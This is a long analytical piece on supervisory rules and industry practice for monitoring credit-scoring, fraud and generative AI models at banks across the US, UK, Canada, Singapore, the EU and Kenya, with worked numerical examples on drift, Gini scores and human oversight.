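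The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC's bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that term where earlier documents would have used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October. Outside government, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. In the framework, it covers everything US law previously called AI, including ordinary chatbots, and the technology's future potential.

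An AI system can add to risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans, legal violations or breakdowns in operations, and the OCC directs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC's framework has 16 components and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance still covers other models. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency expects to update it regularly.

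How strictly a bank controls a system could depend less on the system's technical sophistication than on the harm it might do, how much it decides by itself and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes software that only follows fixed rules from its definition of a model, so an examiner could pay close attention to a payment agent that the guidance does not cover.

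*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's monitoring component. A bank may set its measures, limits and reporting according to the possible harm, how independently the system acts, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

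These two targets need different checks. If the bank's assistant sent a customer's money to a fraudster once in 100,000 conversations, the bank would have about 36 thefts a year. Like the wrong refunds, they would barely affect the average and would rarely turn up in a random sample. The bank would need to check every transfer directly, for example by asking the customer to confirm before money goes to a new account.

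The OCC lists testing separately, as part of the evidence that controls keep working. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on how important the use is. For systems that could do more harm or act more independently, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system, keep operating without it and remedy any harm to customers. The bank could rehearse this by switching off its assistant on a quiet morning and measuring how long customers wait for an employee. The April guidance doesn't describe a comparable exercise.

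The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and must have the authority and the practical ability to step in. Someone who is watching can still lack that practical ability. If the assistant completes a refund in two seconds and a manager checks a screen every 15 minutes, the manager can stop later refunds but not those already paid.

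The OCC uses "may" and "could" throughout these passages. Morrison Foerster reports that the framework creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks nevertheless tend to follow such documents closely. A bank that knows which questions an examiner may ask has reason to prepare answers. Those answers show that the bank has documents and controls, but an examiner would need the monitoring results to judge whether the controls catch failures.

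Supervisors also question banks directly. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite people familiar with the matter who said three US regulators were asking banks about their most advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents to defend against hackers and whether they could control increasingly independent systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption. These concerns are mostly about attacks and breakdowns, which can do damage within hours, and less about the slow decline of a credit model.

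### The state examiners' guide

US states charter and supervise many banks alongside the federal agencies. In September 2026 state regulators published a guide for examining AI, with questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), whereas the April guidance does not. By November, states were making AI part of routine supervision of banks and other financial companies, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

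The guide could reach far more institutions than the federal texts. American Banker reports that states supervise about 79% of US banks, and few US banks have more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's framework guides only OCC examiners, who do not supervise state-chartered banks. A small state-chartered bank that uses a vendor's chatbot might therefore first hear about AI monitoring from a state examiner.

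Monitoring is also hardest for small banks. A bank that makes 50 loans a month with a default rate of 4% can expect 24 defaults a year. Its default rate would have to rise by about 40% before a year of complete outcomes gave a clear signal. An examiner would probably learn more by asking such a bank about data feeds, missed payments and the supplier's own monitoring than by requesting its yearly AUC.

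### Britain

The PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. The PRA cannot fine a firm simply for departing from a supervisory statement, but the statement shows how the PRA interprets its binding rules. The PRA expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

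The PRA defines models more broadly than the US agencies do. Its definition allows qualitative outputs, so it can include systems that produce text. The PRA also says firms should consider similar controls for complex decision rules that strongly affect the business, even if those rules don't count as models. It decided against a separate principle for AI, so the same five principles apply to scorecards and language models.

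To cover edge cases, the PRA expects developers to test a model's performance under past conditions and plausible future ones. Firms should set limits for acceptable performance and use monitoring to decide whether a model needs adjustment, recalibration or replacement. The PRA's statement is more specific than the US text about how firms should respond to poor performance. A firm should consider restricting a model's use if tests show a significant breach of its limits or suggest that one is likely. Restricting use before a breach is valuable in lending, where defaults are slow to appear. The firm should also control the manual corrections it applies to a model's output. The PRA leaves the firm to choose the measures, the baseline and the limits.

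The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan to write new rules for AI. That year it also began a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which selected firms work with the FCA and a technical partner on how to assess an AI system as they introduce it to real customers. The first group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

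This scheme could compare results before release to results with customers, which most of the evidence on language models does not do. For the comparison to be useful to others, the firms would have to record their predictions before launch and publish their failures as well as their successes. The participants also applied to take part, and firms with weak testing may be less likely to apply, so the results would probably make the gap look smaller than it is elsewhere.

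### Canada and Singapore

Canada's OSFI published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Banks can use it to prepare before then, but it is not yet a supervisory expectation. OSFI's guidelines are not laws, but OSFI can respond to poor risk management with closer supervision and other measures.

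OSFI organises the guideline around a model's life, from design to withdrawal. It expects institutions to decide in advance what counts as a breach of acceptable performance, who must be told and what happens next. As in Britain, the institution sets the thresholds. It must also keep the old version of a model for a time, as a benchmark or as a fallback if the new one fails. Riskier models should get more effort, and OSFI considers a model's complexity and autonomy as well as the money that depends on it.

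The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published draft guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025 and asked for comments by the end of January 2026. The draft covers all types of AI, including generative AI and agents, but excludes models that don't use AI. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt after MAS publishes the final version.

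The draft MAS guidelines ask institutions to list their uses of AI and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Testing, human oversight, monitoring and the control of later changes depend on that rating. A breach of MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when judging an institution's risk. This gives the guidelines more weight than the US text, in which the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for non-compliance alone.

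### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes binding duties. It classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Systems that assess loans to companies are not in this category. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it is both provider and deployer.

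Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. They must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. A bank that buys the system can use that accuracy figure as a baseline only if the provider measured it on borrowers similar to the bank's own. An AUC of 0.80 among German mortgage customers is weak evidence of how the system will perform on students applying for credit cards in Spain.

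After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

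These duties protect applicants more than the bank. If a model predicts a 4% default rate and 8% of borrowers default, the bank loses money, but the error may not threaten anyone's rights. If the model wrongly rejects most applicants with a foreign credit history, the bank may lose little, but the harm to those applicants could trigger the duty to suspend. Tracking only defaults would miss these wrongful rejections, so the bank would also need to monitor approvals by group and investigate unexplained differences.

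Under the AI Act, a bank or other financial institution that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the deployer's monitoring duty. Banks can also build the provider's monitoring plan into their existing systems. A bank's financial supervisor will therefore largely determine the details of what it monitors, even though the duty comes from the Act.

These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. Lenders need to check which date now applies.

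### Where the texts part

| Text | Start | Legal force | Treatment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Advisory; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Excluded |
| OCC framework | November 2026 | Guides examiners, creates no expectations for banks | Main subject |
| PRA's SS1/23 | May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | Same principles as other models |
| OSFI's E-23 | May 2027 | Supervisory expectations | Same guideline as other models |
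| MAS draft | 12 months after the final version | Guidelines that can affect a firm's risk rating | Same guidelines as other AI |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 in the original timetable | Law, with fines | Same high-risk duties if used for consumer credit scoring |

A binding duty gives a bank a stronger reason to pay for monitoring, but it does not settle how good the monitoring has to be. A lender could satisfy an inspector with a monthly PSI report and still miss a change in which borrowers default. Advisory texts make it easier for a bank to drop checks that do not suit its models, but also to drop useful checks that cost money. The criticism of the April guidance in the American Banker article was that the agencies had removed a framework for generative AI without replacing it. The OCC's framework addresses part of that criticism, but only for the banks the OCC supervises.

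One reason to treat generative AI differently is that a supplier can change a model without notice, so an annual review designed for a scorecard would come far too late. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC holds that some principles of model risk management can still guide the use of these systems, with adjustments for how fast they change, how much their answers vary and how far the bank depends on outside suppliers.

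Separate regimes cause trouble when one decision involves both kinds of system. Suppose a language model extracts applicants' monthly income from their bank statements, and the bank's scorecard uses that figure. After an update, the language model starts counting transfers between an applicant's own accounts as income. An applicant who earns $3,000 and moves $1,000 from savings each month now appears to earn $4,000, so the scorecard underestimates the risk.

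In the United States, the April guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. The scorecard's validators might take the income figure as given, and the language model's team might check only whether its summaries read well. The British and Canadian texts cover both systems under one framework, although that does not guarantee that anyone tests them together. A US bank can arrange such testing itself by making one person responsible for the whole decision and comparing a sample of extracted incomes with the original statements after every update.

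## What practitioners in finance report

Supervisors set out how banks should monitor their models, but the evidence on what banks do comes mostly from surveys, interviews and opinion articles, in which practitioners describe their own work or argue for the rules they want.

### Surveys of British firms

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The 106 firms that replied to the first survey most often checked their machine-learning models by monitoring results and comparing them with benchmarks. Their most common safeguards were automatic alerts and human approval.

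In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks on how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. About a third said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. Britain had gone into lockdown five months earlier, so a bank that measures loan outcomes after 12 months could not yet know how its lockdown loans would turn out. Its answer must have relied on early arrears, changes in inputs, or models with faster outcomes, such as fraud models. Early arrears were a poor guide at the time because lenders had let many borrowers postpone payments. Banks with weak monitoring may also have reported no decline because they hadn't noticed one.

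The third survey, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), added questions on generative AI. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, it covered 118 firms. Three quarters of them used AI, and nearly half of those firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought models from suppliers. Of the firms surveyed, 84% said someone was accountable for their approach to AI. Somebody must have the authority to restrict a model when there is an alert, but the figure does not show whether the accountable person sees the alerts.

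The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a notice on a law firm's website, encouraged all firms to reply by 31 July. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
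| Firms that have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give their agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| AI systems firms consider most important that come from third parties | 53% |
| Firms that say they understand these third-party systems in depth | 24% |
| Firms that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety | 81% |
| Cloud and computing relationships that are with just three suppliers | 79% |

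About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the 2% is about two firms. Even in a random sample of that size, the 24% could be off by about eight percentage points. This sample was probably not random, because firms that have thought hard about AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it.

The share of firms that say they understand their suppliers' systems in depth and the share that rely mainly on their suppliers' word add up to 105%. If both shares cover the same set of firms, at least 5% of firms are in both groups. The two can be compatible, but the overlap suggests that "in depth" means different things to different people.

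A firm can monitor a system without understanding how it works. For example, a bank can check a purchased fraud model's alerts against confirmed fraud, or run the same prompts through a rented language model every day. The supplier's assurance is a poor substitute for these checks because it may be based on results from other banks' customers.

The bank may also bear most of the cost if a supplier's system makes a mistake. An opinion article in American Banker states that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for an assistant that wrongly refunds $3 million, the bank would recover at most $200,000 from the supplier.

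Firms are more cautious about trading. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Human involvement gives someone a chance to catch a model's error before it causes a loss. It offers less protection against errors from a shared supplier, because one faulty update could make several firms' systems miscalculate risk at the same time, and each firm's monitoring would show only its own part of the problem.

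### What supervisors found when they looked

In mid-2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. Its observations, published that December, described banks that tracked live models against set limits and had fallbacks for important uses. Their controls for generative AI were at an earlier stage. MAS wanted to spread good practice, so it focused on examples that other banks could copy and did not count how many banks fell short.

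The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, also includes examples of poor practice. The FCA took its examples from supervisory work, contact with the industry and its AI Lab, which runs the AI Live Testing scheme. Firms seem to want this kind of help. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that many participants in talks with the Bank of England saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI and would rather supervisors shared what they had observed. Firms have an interest in preferring this approach, because examples of good practice are not binding.

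These reviews can't confirm or refute the survey results because they give examples, not percentages. Supervisors have looked into those examples, but nobody has checked the percentages in the surveys. For a proper comparison, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the firms that responded and check their answers.

The replies are probably flattering, because firms know that their supervisor is asking, even though the Bank publishes only anonymous, combined results. The person who fills in the form may also know the firm's policy better than its practice. The American Banker article distinguishes a policy against unapproved AI tools, which is only an instruction, from governance, which requires evidence that staff follow it. The article asks whether banks have a list of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers. A bank without such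 a list would understate its use of AI even if it answered honestly.

Two banks could both say that they monitor their credit models monthly, even if analysts at one investigated 40 alerts last year and restricted a model twice, while software at the other emails reports to someone who no longer works there. A survey could distinguish between them by asking when an alert last led the firm to restrict or change a model.

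### Credit scoring in Nairobi

From February to November 2025, Mwesigwa and colleagues studied credit scoring in Kenya by following four start-ups, along with people at banks, phone companies and public bodies. They held 32 interviews with 30 people, about 38 hours in all, and attended 11 industry events. The start-ups, whose names are pseudonyms, gave only partial access and guarded their methods, and nobody audited the figures that interviewees quoted. The study is therefore better evidence of how practitioners think about drift than of how well their models perform.

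**How often to update.** A data scientist at a large bank said the bank had at least 25 models and updated its behavioural models every month. Behavioural models score existing customers, partly on their repayment history, while application models score new ones. Moonshot, a start-up that supplies credit scores to lenders, had at least 15 models and chose to update them less regularly. Its interviewee argued that sound assumptions about borrowers' psychology mattered more than constant updates.

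The right interval between updates depends partly on the length of the loan. Moonshot's models cover loans from seven days to two years. A lender knows within weeks whether a seven-day loan has gone bad, so a monthly update can use complete and recent outcomes. For two-year loans, an update this month would add only the outcomes of loans made two years ago. The study does not compare default rates under the two approaches, so it can't show whether Moonshot's choice costs its clients money.

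Moonshot's assumptions about psychology had been wrong before. Its first model favoured people with a lot of money passing through their accounts, assuming they would easily repay a loan of about $4. Only about 20% of the loans were repaid. Moonshot's interviewee explained that these borrowers didn't mind the small penalties, often owed money to five or six lenders, and repaid them in whatever order suited them. The lender could hardly have learned this from past data, because it had not yet made such loans. Because it started with tiny loans, it lost little money finding out.

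**Borrowers who game their limits.** Moonshot then replaced yes-or-no decisions with varying loan limits, which started lower for riskier borrowers. This gave borrowers a reason to act in whatever way raised their limit. Moonshot looks for signs of this, such as one phone used for 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that poorer and rural Kenyans often share phones, so a check on who uses a device can mistake ordinary sharing for fraud.

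**High test scores and many defaults.** The interviewees judged models by the Gini coefficient, a rescaled version of the AUC:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

A data scientist at a bank considered a Gini of 0.6 good for a behavioural model and a Gini of at least 0.3 decent for an application model. These correspond to AUCs of 0.80 and 0.65. A product manager at a bank had seen scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 whose loans then defaulted at rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that a Gini that high should produce default rates of 3% to 6%, so the real Gini was probably far lower.

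The Gini measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants would default, and a model ranks all 300 as riskier than the other 700, which gives it a perfect Gini of 1. If the lender approves the safest 900, it still lends to 200 people who default, a rate of 22%. The product manager's scorecards may have ranked borrowers less well in live use than in testing, or the lenders may have approved too many people. To find out, the lenders would have to recalculate the Gini on the loans they made.

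The same manager said that 20% to 30% of new borrowers in the mass market default, but those who repay usually go on repaying, so lenders use the good customers to cover the losses on the bad ones. This makes business sense, but it can hide a failing application model:

| | New borrowers | Their default rate | Repeat borrowers | Their default rate | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
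| Year 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 35% | 80% | 5% | 11% |

In this invented example, the default rate among new borrowers rises by 10 percentage points while the overall rate falls by 4. A lender that watched only the overall rate would think its models had improved.

Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund in 2022 to lend small sums by phone to people whom other lenders rejected. An engineer at a phone company said the fund's scoring ignored signals that other lenders used, such as sports betting and the amount of money passing through an account. The government also chose not to report defaulters to the credit bureaus. The engineer said repayment was well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans in general. A civil rights group put the default rate at 68.3%.

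Interviewees blamed politics for the result, although some of them work for companies that lend to the same people. The two decisions would also do different kinds of damage. Leaving out useful inputs makes a model worse at telling borrowers apart, and this is the only damage better scoring could have repaired. Removing the penalty for default gives the same borrowers less reason to repay, which is concept shift for any model trained on loans that carried the penalty.

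### The argument over the April 2026 guidance

US practitioners have argued since April 2026 about the federal agencies' decision to exclude generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on model risk. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended her own agency's recent change to the guidance in a speech published on 1 May, saying that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time (Federal Reserve, 2026).

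The American Banker article accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models. The guidance was written for statistical models that give the same answer each time, and applying it rigidly was slowing careful projects as well as careless ones. The article objects that nothing replaced it, even though examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems. Its main concern is agents that pass work to each other, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It cites a finding by Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells AI monitoring tools, and its finding concerns a compromised agent, not one that makes ordinary mistakes.

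Chris Stanley, in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, sees the exclusion as a challenge to banks, not a reprieve. He expects more guidance and notes that other rules still apply. Auditors, for example, already trace how a generative tool's output passes through a bank's credit models into its loan-loss reserves. Stanley also stresses the risk of not using AI. If a bank has to spend as long validating a tool that finds security flaws as it spends validating a loan-loss model, attackers with similar tools will find the flaws first.

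Stanley reports that practitioners consider traditional validation "nearly impossible" for these tools, because suppliers keep updating them and staff keep finding new uses. This goes too far, because a bank can test one version of an assistant on permitted tasks and repeat the tests after an update. It can't validate every use staff might invent, but it can block uses it hasn't tested. Stanley also groups fraud-detection models with generative AI, although the guidance still covers fraud models that are neither generative nor agentic.

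Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, had made a similar case a year before the guidance changed. Breeden wants continuous monitoring to replace validation as the main control on language models. He heads Deep Future Analytics, a company that supplies analytics to lenders, and an association of model risk managers, so more spending on model risk would suit him. His proposals are specific enough to judge on their merits, though:

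- People who watch for rare failures lose concentration and come to trust the machine, so a second language model should check a sample of messages first and pass the doubtful ones to staff.
- The second model should not have to decide whether a message is "ethical". It should compare the message with a list of statements that ought to be true of it, such as "the customer was told the fee".
- The bank should decide in advance which results would make it disconnect the system, and keep a replacement ready.

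The last is the most expensive. If an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and an employee needs six minutes for each, replacing it would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Few banks would keep that many trained staff on standby. Breeden warns that organisations will be reluctant to switch off a faulty system they depend on, and suggests running a second model alongside the first. A second model would help if the first failed, but not if both relied on the same out-of-date documents.

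Tyche Consulting predicts that examiners will fill the gap in the guidance with their own judgement. It lists other texts that still apply to AI, including the agencies' 2023 guidance on managing suppliers. Tyche sells advice to financial firms, which are more likely to buy it when the rules are unclear, but its prediction is plausible. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

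Patrick Harker is less troubled by the lack of new rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Harker, now a professor at the Wharton School, was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, so he knows the tools well but may also be biased toward a system he helped run.

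Even without a rule about AI, an examiner checking how a bank controls its operations can use existing powers to ask to see an assistant's refund records and find out who can switch it off. It is harder for the examiner to say how many conversations the bank should grade or how many wrong answers are too many. The OCC's framework of November 2026 has since given its examiners questions to ask about AI, but it sets no standard for the answers.

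Examiners also need the power to act on what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. If that is right, an examiner could find a weakness with the tools Harker has in mind and still struggle to make the bank fix it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because US supervisors keep the findings of individual bank examinations confidential.
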